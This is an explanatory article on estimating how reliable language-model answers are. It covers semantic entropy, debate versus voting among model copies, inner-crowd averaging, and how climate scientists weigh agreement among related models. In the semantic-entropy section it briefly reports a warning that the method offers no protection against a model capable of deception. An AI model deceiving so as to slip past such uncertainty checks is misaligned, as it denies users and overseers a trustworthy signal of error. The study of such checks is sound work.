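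Kim and colleagues saw a larger change when they added an instruction allowing the model to say "I don't know". Errors that persisted across every variation fell from 36% to 4% of wrong answers, and errors in which the model expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. These percentages cover only questions the model got wrong, so they don't show how often the instruction makes a model withhold a correct answer.

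The students in Ding's data wrote their own prompts, so the data incidentally test the effect of wording. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question, meaning that at least 80% of the samples agreed and no more than 30% were right. On average, only two or three students tried each question with a given model, so this is weaker evidence than ten deliberate paraphrases would provide.

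### Two guesses from one person

People also give different answers when asked the same question twice. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked for a second guess either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Adding an immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess, and adding a delayed one improved it about a third as much.

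Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The wisdom of the inner crowd in three large natural experiments*, analysed 1.2 million entries to competitions in which casino visitors estimated how many objects a container held. Averaging one person's guesses made the estimate more accurate, and a delay between the guesses improved it further. But averaging many guesses by the same person was barely better than averaging two guesses by different people.

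A little algebra shows why there is a limit. Write a person's guess as the truth plus a personal bias $b$, which stays the same from guess to guess, plus random noise with variance $s^2$. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ guesses is then

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

Averaging more guesses from one person shrinks the second term but not the first. If different people's biases are independent and average out to zero, averaging one guess from each of two people halves both terms, giving $(b^2 + s^2)/2$ for people with biases of typical size. This roughly equals $b^2$, the limit for one person, only if $b^2$ and $s^2$ are about equal. On these assumptions, around half of the squared error in a typical single guess comes from a personal bias that repeatedly asking the same person would not remove.

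A model's samples have an advantage over a person's guesses because each sample is generated without access to the others, while someone who guesses again immediately remembers the first guess and may stay close to it. But a person can forget the first guess over three weeks and think about the question afresh. A model that its developer has not updated starts from exactly the same state each time, and its consistent errors correspond to $b$.

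### A panel made from copies of one model

If a second person's guess is much more useful than a second guess from the same person, a developer might try to make one model act like several people. The simplest way is to assign roles, such as telling one copy that it is an oceanographer and another that it is a statistician. The copies have the same training and so may have the same gaps in knowledge, but their roles might lead them to use different parts of what they learned.

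Ku's exam study partly tests whether giving a model a role makes it more accurate. One prompt described the model as an instructor with a perfect score on the exam and told it to work through the options methodically. Across the 1,037 questions, none of the eight models differed significantly in accuracy between this prompt, the bare question and a prompt demanding only the letter of the answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the bare question and 98.6% with the instructor prompt. The two small models had plenty of room to improve, at about 57% and 63%, but didn't benefit significantly either. But the exam needs no specialist knowledge, and Ku didn't combine different roles into a panel, so roles might still help more with scientific questions.

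A more ambitious approach is debate, in which several copies answer, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again. Du, Li and colleagues proposed this in 2023 and reported that it beat a plain vote among the same number of copies. But each copy answers more often in a debate than in a vote. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods using the same number of answers for each, with GPT-3.5 on grade-school maths problems. Three copies that debated for two rounds produced nine answers and scored 83.0%, while a simple vote over nine independent samples scored 88.2%.

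Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Debate or Vote*. On seven benchmarks, voting alone accounted for most of the gains usually credited to debate. In their mathematical model, a round of debate can change a copy's belief in the right answer, but on average it neither raises nor lowers that belief.

However, the probabilities that real models state can drift. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) revise a stated probability after reading one from another copy of the same model. The claims included popular falsehoods, such as the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory. If each round of exchange shifts a group's average belief by $b$, after $T$ rounds it has moved by $Tb$, up to the limits of 0 and 1. A shift of 0.03 per round would take a group from 30% belief to 90% in twenty rounds,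 whether or not the claim is true.

Dhayalkar ran real groups of twelve copies of a model and used the measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000. In the simulations, four of the eight models tended to reach confident belief in false claims. In the real groups, Qwen2.5-7B ended at an average belief of 0.73 in false claims and Gemma-3-4B at 0.79. Llama-3.1-8B ended at 0.14, because its copies tended to move towards the truth on both true and false claims. Discussion can therefore bring out knowledge that a model already has, but whether it does depends on the model. The real groups discussed only two false claims, and the process was simpler than debate because the copies exchanged probabilities in set phrases without giving arguments. The results may not hold for much larger models.

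The IPCC suggests that its authors write private notes before they discuss a finding. Independent samples are the closest equivalent for a single model. If copies of an assistant debate, their votes before the debate are more informative about the model than a unanimous vote afterward, because the later votes are partly copied from the earlier ones.

Telling one copy of the model to object doesn't necessarily help. In *Unanimously Wrong*, a devil's-advocate instruction changed none of 746 unanimous votes. Retrieved documents that argued against the answer did better, overturning 14.0–26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers on three medical tests and only 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. Irrelevant documents overturned just 1.0% of the wrong answers, so the content of the documents mattered, not just the added text.

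## Semantic entropy: measuring spread in meaning

Calculating a vote share requires deciding which answers match. This is easy when the answers are numbers or letters, but an assistant usually answers in sentences, and ten samples can make the same claim in ten different wordings. A program that compared only the text would find no agreement among them. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) to address this problem. The method groups the answers by meaning and then measures how widely they spread over the groups.

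### From ten answers to one number

Entropy, a measure from information theory, is zero when one outcome is certain and rises as probability spreads over more outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with a probability of 50%, "Rome" with 40% and "London" with 10%. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer were "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings would still be 0.94, although the model would name Paris 90% of the time. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before calculating the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

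One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "The fish suffocated" and "the fish died from lack of oxygen" entail each other. "The fish suffocated" also entails "the fish died", but the reverse doesn't hold because a fish can die in other ways, so those two answers go into different groups. The software checks each answer together with the question, since "Paris" entails nothing by itself but is a complete reply to a question about France's capital.

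Kuhn and colleagues used a second model, DeBERTa-large, to check whether answers meant the same thing. Other researchers had trained this small model to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. Its judgments were right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given passage, based on 300 answers that Kuhn and colleagues labelled by hand.

Next, the software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If $x$ is the question, $s$ an answer and $c$ a group of answers with the same meaning, then

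$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x).$$

The sum should cover every meaning the model could express, but the software has probabilities only for the meanings that appear in its samples, so it rescales them to add up to 1. Some developers don't reveal the probabilities of their models' answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore added a version that needs only counts. If $n_c$ of $M$ answers fall into group $c$, it uses $n_c/M$ in place of $p(c \mid x)$. They found that this version works about as well.

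As an example, a user asks why the fish in a certain lake died, and the software draws ten answers. Seven blame a lack of oxygen, two a pesticide and one a disease. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy that goes with the natural logarithm. The table compares this with other ways in which ten answers might divide.

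| Sizes of the groups | Vote share | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The vote share is the same in the second and third rows, but the entropy is higher in the third because the dissenting answers disagree with one another. The two scores can rank questions in opposite orders. An even split between two answers has lower entropy than a split of 7, 2 and 1, although its leading answer has less support. So entropy better reflects how many different things the model might have said, and is a poor guide to how likely the leading answer is to be right. The entropy in the top row is zero even if the pesticide killed the fish, which would make all ten answers wrong.

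Ni and colleagues prefer their version of the vote share because it needs only one comparison per sample. Fully grouping ten answers can take 45 comparisons, each made in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues consider this a small amount of computation compared with generating the answers. That's fair when the checker is as small as theirs, but less obviously so when a large model does the checking.

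### The 2024 test

Farquhar and colleagues designed their test around confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the G12C mutation of the KRAS protein and sometimes named G12D instead. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links this behaviour to training that rewards fluent answers more than admissions of ignorance.

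Some earlier evidence had already linked spread in meaning to error. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per trivia question from OPT, a model with 30 billion parameters. The answers had 3.89 different meanings on average when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. Semantic entropy predicted whether the model was right with an AUROC of 0.83, but simply counting the meanings reached 0.79.

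The 2024 test was broader, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and simple maths word problems, with 400 test questions from each. Six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered them: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon and one of Mistral. Some of the questions normally come with a passage that contains the answer, but Farquhar and colleagues left it out because the models would have made too few mistakes to study. They drew ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 to compute the entropy, and one more at 0.1 as the model's best answer. GPT-4 then judged whether that answer matched the reference answer.

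They compared semantic entropy with three other scores and averaged the results over all 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Method | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Measures spread over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Shows the model several of its answers, then reads off the probability it gives to the main one being true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Measures spread over wordings | 0.691 |
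| Embedding regression | Trains a classifier on the model's internal state, using questions with known answers | 0.687 |

The result varied little between models, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81 across families and sizes. Semantic entropy also doesn't require training on questions with known answers, whereas the trained classifier did worse when it was tested on a different set of questions from the one it was trained on.

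These results come from 2023 models, however, and an AUROC can overstate how well a method works. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) cites earlier findings that answer length can distort such comparisons. If long answers tend to get high uncertainty scores and the automatic judge also tends to mark them wrong, a score can look good just because it tracks length. Farquhar and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts against human ones and asked for single-sentence answers, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

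They call their figures a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the test included every kind of error. That is reasonable, but a user usually wants to know whether an answer is wrong for any reason, and for that purpose 0.790 is the actual score rather than a lower bound.

Farquhar and colleagues say that the method does not address consistent errors that a model learned from false training data, falsehoods that it produces because training rewarded them, or systematic failures of reasoning. These may look like confabulations to a user, but Farquhar and colleagues think they have different causes and need separate remedies. Kuhn and colleagues had earlier warned that the method offers no protection against a model capable of deception.

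### When most of the errors are popular beliefs

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, a likely source of consistent errors. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured semantic entropy on it in *The Confidence Manifold*, with five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. Wrong answers varied more, with a mean entropy of 0.115 compared with 0.060 for right ones, but the gap was smaller than the standard deviation of either group (0.142 and 0.089). The AUROC was 0.58, not much better than guessing. In a separate comparison of four models, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.60 for each.

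An AUROC of 0.58 may seem to contradict the 0.790 from 2024, but both can be right. Because AUROC depends on which wrong answers are drawn, it is an average over the kinds of wrong answer in the test. If a share $q$ of the wrong answers are confabulations and the rest are consistent errors, then

$$\text{AUROC} = q\,A_{\text{confabulation}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{consistent}},$$

where each $A$ is the AUROC for that kind of error alone. The second can hardly exceed 0.5, because a consistent error has almost no entropy. As an illustration, let the method score 0.9 on confabulations and 0.5 on consistent errors. It would then reach 0.79 on a test where 73% of the wrong answers are confabulations, and 0.58 where only 20% are. The same method could produce both results on different mixtures of errors.

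The mixture may not explain the whole difference, because Cho and colleagues also used other models, half as many samples and a lower temperature. But they ran a version of P(True) on Qwen2-7B with one prompt, changing only the set of questions. It scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on three sets and 0.48 on the fourth, TruthfulQA. P(True) isn't semantic entropy, but it too depends on the model's output.

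The models may still contain some information about which answers are wrong. Cho and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of the same four models, using answers labelled right or wrong, and it reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94 on TruthfulQA. However, the classifier judged answers from the test set, not text the models had written. Classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA also did much worse on other questions, with averages from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models.

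### Deciding when two answers mean the same

The result depends on how the answers are grouped, and reasonable people can disagree about the grouping. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One answer gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The year doesn't entail the day, so the method put the answers into separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

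Scientific answers often differ in detail like this. For example, two of the seven answers that blame the fish deaths on a lack of oxygen might add that an algal bloom used up the oxygen. Strict two-way entailment would then put those two in their own group. The groups would become 5, 2, 2 and 1, and the entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.22, although none of the seven answers contradicts another.

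A looser rule groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Farquhar and colleagues used this rule for biographies, where the answers were short. With longer answers, the grouping could depend on the order of the answers, because the software compares a new answer only with the first member of each group. For example, "an algal bloom used up the oxygen" and "sewage used up the oxygen" both entail "the oxygen ran out". If the general answer comes first, all three end up in one group. If the algal bloom answer comes first and the sewage answer second, those two end up in separate groups.

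The choice of checker also matters. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers, and its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. DeBERTa worked better for the biographies.

Grouping also complicates the most recent evidence. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY, tested semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 and three other models. It used seven sets of questions, including general knowledge, financial summaries and handwritten cheques. On GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62, so on some sets it did no better than guessing. Depending on the set, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions with wrong answers.

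These results don't show how the original method would do on GPT-5.4, because Pawar and colleagues did not group answers by entailment. They used embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, and grouped answers whose similarity passed a threshold. Two summaries that differ in one figure can be very similar by this measure and still contradict each other. A variant that uses the degrees of similarity directly, without grouping, raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on the cheques. GPT-5.4's answers evidently did vary in a useful way that the grouping had hidden. The variant helped less or not at all on the other sets. Each set had between 30 and 200 questions, so small differences mean little.

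Pawar and colleagues also tried two corrections for meanings the model might have expressed but didn't in the sample. Neither helped much, with scores from 0.48 to 0.63. One estimates the missing meanings partly from the number of groups that contain a single answer, but no such groups exist when all ten answers are in one group.

A more promising addition was the probability the model gave to each token, which can show uncertainty even when every answer means the same. A score based on these probabilities reached 0.56 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4. But depending on the question set, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers with only one meaning group had a lower uncertainty score than the median right answer.

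### Splitting long answers into claims

Research assistants often write several paragraphs, and two long answers can agree on nine facts and differ on a tenth. Neither entails the other, so each would form its own group, and the entropy would be high for almost any long answer. Regenerating each sentence doesn't solve this, because the model might write about a person's family in one sample and their career in the next.

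Farquhar and colleagues tested a way round this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. A language model split the text into 150 factual claims, and the researchers found that 45 were false. For each claim, the model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. The researchers computed the entropy of those three answers plus the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions to score the claim.

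The procedure detected false claims better than two baselines, one of which simply asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. It required 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims. The test was small, covering only 21 biographies. Farquhar and colleagues report that most of the procedure's errors came from questions that didn't address the point of the claim.

A false claim can make the claims after it look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first false claim in a run with those that immediately followed it, using four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims, falling from 0.255 to 0.167 for the largest model. There were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones.

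If a biography wrongly describes someone as a chemist, for example, a chemistry degree is a natural next detail, and the model may mention one in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure could have this weakness, because the prompt for each new answer includes the text so far. Leaving that text out might help, though some questions would then be unclear.

Chakrabarti's paper is a single-author preprint on small models. It also compares false claims with other false claims, so the drop in entropy doesn't show how many a detector would miss.

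### Questions with several defensible answers

Spread in meaning can come from an ambiguous question as well as from ignorance. "When did the dam open?" could refer to the ceremony or to the day it first produced power, and a model that knows both dates might give each half the time. One of the question sets Pawar and colleagues used consists of ambiguous questions like this. Wrong answers fell into a single group less often there than on any other set, yet semantic entropy still had an AUROC of only 0.62 on GPT-5.4, probably because the right answers varied as well. An assistant can deal with some of these cases by making the question more precise and sampling again, and if the spread disappears, the wording caused it.

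A divided field is harder to recognise. Hydrologists might be split over whether lower rainfall or farming reduced a river's flow. A model that learned from both camps might produce five answers of each kind, and the entropy of 0.69 would reflect a real division of opinion. But a model that knew nothing about the river and guessed between two obvious causes would get the same score.

A better-informed model might answer in all ten samples that hydrologists disagree about rainfall and farms. The answers would all mean the same thing, so the entropy would be zero even though agreement among scientists is low. The entropy would also be zero if a model answered "I don't know" ten times. Farquhar and colleagues handled a version of this problem in the biographies by setting the entropy to its maximum whenever more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

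Statisticians often divide uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that would remain even if the right model were known, as with a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) applies this division to meanings and finds that semantic entropy equals the aleatoric part, calculated as if the given model were the right one. The epistemic part depends on what other plausible models would answer, so one model's samples can't reveal it. For example, two plausible models could give different answers, each repeating its own ten times, and both would have a semantic entropy of zero.

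The terms are a little awkward here, because a model's ignorance of a drug's target is not like a coin toss. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and they attribute the errors they detect to missing knowledge. Both descriptions can be true, because a model that lacks an answer often spreads its probability over several. High semantic entropy is a good reason to look the answer up, since it shows that the model has no settled answer to the question as worded, but it doesn't show that scientists disagree.

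Low entropy is even weaker evidence. The figures from Pawar and colleagues limit the likelihood ratio when all ten answers mean the same. On the ambiguous questions, this happened for 39% of the wrong answers. Even if it happened for every right answer, the ratio would be only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, which raises an even chance of being right to 72%. On the financial summaries, the figure was 99%, so the ratio is at most 1.01 and the user learns almost nothing. Grouping by entailment might separate more of the wrong answers and so raise both limits. But the ratio would still concern only whether this model's answer is right, and an IPCC author team rating agreement would also need to know who else accepts it.

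## How climate science treats agreement among related models

A developer can put a question to other companies' models to see whether they give the same answer. Climate scientists have done something similar for decades. They can't run an experiment on the future, so they compare projections from dozens of climate models, many of which are related.

A climate model is a computer simulation that divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Some processes, such as cloud formation, are smaller than the boxes, so modellers approximate them with simplified formulas, which vary between institutes. A multi-model ensemble is a set of results from many models that simulate the same scenario, such as a particular path of future emissions. The IPCC's Fourth, Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports relied on ensembles from the third, fifth and sixth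 phases, respectively, of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP).

Nobody selects the models in a collection such as CMIP3 to be representative. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) explains that CMIP3 generally accepted output from any centre willing to take part, and some institutes submitted more than one version of a model. Climate scientists call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity". If 90% of its models project more rain, that doesn't mean there is a 90% chance of more rain, because the percentage depends on which models the institutes submitted.

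### Agreement on a map

On a typical IPCC map of future rainfall, colours show the average change across the models, and lines mark the places where the models disagree. The *Atlas* chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report describes two ways of drawing the lines. The simpler one counts how many models agree on whether rainfall will increase or decrease. Places where at least 80% agree have no lines, and all others have diagonal lines. With 30 models, 24 projecting more rain would count as high agreement, and 23 would count as low.

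The threshold is a convention. The Fifth Assessment Report's physical-science maps required 90% of models to agree, and two later special reports used 66%. The Sixth Assessment Report judged 90% too strict for rainfall and rejected 66% because it might communicate weak confidence. If 75% of models projected more rain in a region, that would have counted as agreement in the special reports but not in either full assessment.

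Counting how many models agree on the sign of a change can also mislead. If rainfall in a region will barely change, half the models may project slightly more and half slightly less, but they agree that the change will be small. Power, Delage and colleagues note in *Consensus on Twenty-First-Century Rainfall Projections in Climate Models More Widespread* that people often assume projections are highly uncertain wherever models disagree on the sign.

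The IPCC's advanced method separates such cases by also checking whether each model's change is larger than natural variability. The threshold is the standard deviation of 20-year averages from a simulation without human influence, multiplied by $\sqrt{2} \times 1.645$. The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for a change being the difference between two averages. *Technical Summary*, by Arias, Bellouin and colleagues, gives the final categories.

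| Models whose change exceeds the variability threshold | Models that agree on the sign | Category | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 66% | At least 80% | Robust signal | None |
| At least 66% | Under 80% | Conflicting signals | Crossed lines |
| Under 66% | Any share | No change or no robust signal | Reverse diagonal lines |

These categories apply to single grid boxes. One IPCC map of extreme rainfall in South Asia shows no robust change in individual boxes because local variability is large, but the change for the whole region is robust. Models may agree on a broad claim but disagree on a more precise one, just as a language model's answers may agree on the year of an event but not the day.

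The sign count gives every model equal weight, an approach climate scientists call "model democracy". The *Atlas* keeps this approach, citing the difficulty of measuring how much the models depend on one another.

### The family tree

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, showed that related climate models can be identified from their output alone. They compared how temperature and rainfall varied across space and time in control simulations, which leave out changes such as rising greenhouse gases. They then built a tree by hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar models into groups and the most similar groups into larger ones. Models from the same institution were close together in the tree, as were successive versions of a model and models that shared an atmospheric component.

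*Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) extended the work to the next generation of models. These matched observations better than their predecessors, but most were still strongly tied to them, and some shared ideas and code with each other. So if two successive IPCC reports get the same result from their ensembles, the later result is only partly an independent check on the earlier one.

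A decade later, Kuma and colleagues (2023) traced the ancestry of climate models through their code in *Climate Model Code Genealogy*. According to Eos, a magazine of Earth and space science, their family tree covers 167 models, 114 of which took part in the CMIP phases used for the last three IPCC assessments. They focused on the code for atmospheric physics, which probably contributes most to uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The 167 models fell into only 12 main families, and models in the same family often had similar climate properties. Weighting the models by family partly reconciled the differences between CMIP5 and CMIP6 in the strength of the response to carbon dioxide. Some of the apparent change from CMIP5 to CMIP6 may therefore reflect which families submitted more models.

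### The effective number of models

A simple formula shows how much relatedness can matter. Suppose $n$ models each make an error with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is then

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

For $m$ independent models, it would be $s^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, the number of independent models whose average would be as accurate:

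$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

With 20 models and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 20/6.7, or about 3. As $n$ grows, it approaches $1/\rho$, so adding more models with the same correlation can't raise it above about 3.3.

| Number of models | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

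Correlated errors also make models more likely to meet the 80% rule on the maps by chance. Suppose rainfall in some place will not change, and each of 20 models is equally likely to err in either direction. If the errors are independent, at least 16 models will agree on the sign about 1% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, this happens about 30% of the time.

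Pennell and Reichler estimated the real correlations among the 24 CMIP3 models. They compared each model's simulation of the late twentieth century with observations of 35 quantities, including temperature, rainfall and wind, to map its errors. The average correlation between two models' error maps was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. For those values, the formula above gives an effective number of models from 4.3 down to 1.6.

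Pennell and Reichler used other methods. One of them starts from the table of correlations between all pairs of models and computes its eigenvalues, $\lambda_i$, which measure how much of the variation each independent pattern of error accounts for. The effective number is

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

This gave an estimate of between three and four models. Removing the models' common error pattern beforehand raised the estimate to about 7.5, and a different method gave about 9. The pattern was removed to see what other similarities remained, but the common error is the main danger for someone who relies on the models' agreement, so the lower figures are more relevant.

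The two methods also define the effective number of models differently. The eigenvalue method measures how varied the models' errors are, whereas the simple formula measures how much averaging reduces them, so an effective number is hard to interpret unless its method is stated. When all pairs of models are equally correlated, the eigenvalue method reduces to the simple formula with $\rho^2$ in place of $\rho$. Twenty models with a correlation of 0.3 would then count as about 7 under the eigenvalue method and about 3 under the simple formula.

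When Pennell and Reichler dropped six models that were closely related to others in the ensemble, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%. Most of the similarity evidently came from something broader than shared institutions and code, such as common ways of designing a climate model. But they looked only at errors in simulating the present-day climate, and models with similar errors today could still make different projections.

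Ignoring these correlations can make estimates look far more precise than they are. In *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), the climate scientists who blog as julesandjames criticised the assumption that models scatter independently around the truth. If it held for 20 models, there would be only about a 2% chance that 15 or more were too high, so the truth would almost certainly lie near the middle of the group. They calculated that the assumption implies a 90% interval of 2.7–3.4°C for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's 2007 range was wider, at 2–4.5°C, yet the IPCC gave it only a two-in-three chance or better of being right.

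The Fifth Assessment Report made a rough allowance for errors the models might share. It rated the range covering the middle 90% of model results for global temperature as only "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%.

### Weighting by skill and independence

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, replaced model democracy with unequal votes. The weight of model $i$ is

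$$w_i = \frac{e^{-(D_i/\sigma_D)^2}}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-(S_{ij}/\sigma_S)^2}},$$

where $D_i$ is the model's distance from observations and $S_{ij}$ its distance from model $j$. The constants $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$ set how close counts as close. A model that matches observations badly has a small numerator. A model with many near relatives has a large denominator. If an institute submitted three identical copies of a model that resembled no other, each copy would have a denominator of 3, and together they would carry the weight of one.

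They measured each model's distance from observations using five properties of the climate from 1980 to 2014, including the temperature trend and the year-to-year variability of temperature and air pressure. Using several properties lowers the risk of rewarding a model that matches one of them by luck. They measured the distances between models by comparing maps of average temperature and air pressure. These distances grouped together the models already known to be related.

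If $\sigma_D$ is too small, a few models get nearly all the weight and the range of projections becomes too narrow. To avoid this, Brunner and colleagues treated each model in turn as the real world and weighted the others by how well they matched its past. They chose the strongest weighting for which 80% of the models treated this way had a future within the middle 80% of the weighted projections. In a test that treated the older CMIP5 models as the real world, weighting improved the projections by about 17% on average.

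When applied to 33 CMIP6 models under very high emissions, the method lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century, relative to 1995–2014, from 4.1°C to 3.7°C. Most of the reduction came from giving less weight to some of the models with the most warming, which matched past observations poorly, rather than from discounting related models. Weighting can't remove an error that every model shares, because any weighted average of the models will contain it.

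### When other evidence overrules the ensemble

The models with strong warming were also a problem for the IPCC. In Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather says that about 20% of the CMIP6 models project warming of 5°C or more if carbon dioxide doubled. A simple average would have given each of these "hot models" the same weight as any other model.

The Sixth Assessment Report reported what Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* calls "assessed global warming", which combines model results with constraints from observations. According to the magazine Reason, this lowered projected temperatures by 0.2–0.7°C, depending on the emissions scenario. *Climate simulations* (Hausfather and others, 2022) urged the rest of the field to do the same.

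BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot* reports that the IPCC had ended model democracy, the practice of giving every model one vote. That is true of its global temperature projections, but its maps of agreement still counted every model equally. The correction is also hard to apply to local impacts, because someone planning a city's drains needs daily rainfall from individual models, which an assessed global temperature doesn't supply. Some scientists oppose discounting hot models at all, including Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*.

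The IPCC relied on observations rather than a count of models. The hot models were a minority, but if four-fifths of the ensemble had run hot, the same observations would have been a reason to correct it. The observational evidence has a weakness, though. Scientists use models to infer climate sensitivity from past warming, and the models don't reproduce the observed geographical pattern of that warming.

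### Does agreement confirm the result?

Philosophers disagree about whether agreement among climate models is itself a reason to believe their projections. Wendy Parker argued in 2011 that agreement alone usually isn't enough. An ensemble of opportunity, which collects whatever models are available, doesn't systematically explore the plausible ways of modelling the climate, so all its members could be wrong in the same direction. One would need a further argument that at least some of the models are likely to be right about the question.

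In 2015, Elisabeth Lloyd defended agreement among models as evidence. The models she discussed share a causal core, in which greenhouse gases trap heat, but differ in many other assumptions. Separate evidence supports the core and many of those assumptions. If all these models produce warming, the result doesn't depend on any one institute's choices, and the evidence for the models' various parts together supports it. That evidence provides the kind of further argument Parker asks for, so the two views are closer than they sound.

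Eric Winsberg's 2018 defence uses the philosopher Jonah Schupbach's account of robustness, in which a new method adds support when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier result. If a bathroom scale shows that someone has gained weight, the scale may be faulty. A scale of another make that shows the same gain makes this unlikely, unless it has the same fault. Similarly, if a projection still holds after a change in how the models treat clouds, the old treatment of clouds didn't produce it.

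Harris replies that Schupbach's account doesn't apply to claims about the real climate when the models make incompatible assumptions about it. Unlike two scales, which can both work properly, two models with contradictory rules for clouds can't both be right about the atmosphere. She accepts that agreement may support the narrower claim that a causal mechanism in the models reliably produces the result, though this leaves open whether the real climate behaves that way.

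She also criticises the search for better measures of independence because she thinks it assumes, without argument, that consensus deserves more confidence when the models are more dissimilar. She is right to doubt this. If a model would project more rain whatever the real climate would do, its agreement adds no support, even if its code is unique. The agreement of the five laboratories added none either, because their instruments were too coarse to detect the chemical.

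Pennell and Reichler found that, of 24 climate models, one called FGOAL was the least similar to the others. That difference alone doesn't show whether FGOAL avoids an error the other models share or has an error of its own. The weighting formula partly addresses this by giving less weight to a distinctive model that matches observations poorly. But the observations come from the past, and a model that matches them may still be wrong about a much warmer climate.

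## Agreement among models from different developers

Asking one model the same question twenty times can't expose an error that the model makes every time. A model from another company might expose it, because that company collected its own training text and tuned the model in its own way. If both models date a dam's opening to the 1930s, the second answer adds more evidence the less likely the second model is to repeat the first one's mistakes. Researchers can use questions with known answers to measure how often it repeats them.

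### How often two models make the same mistake

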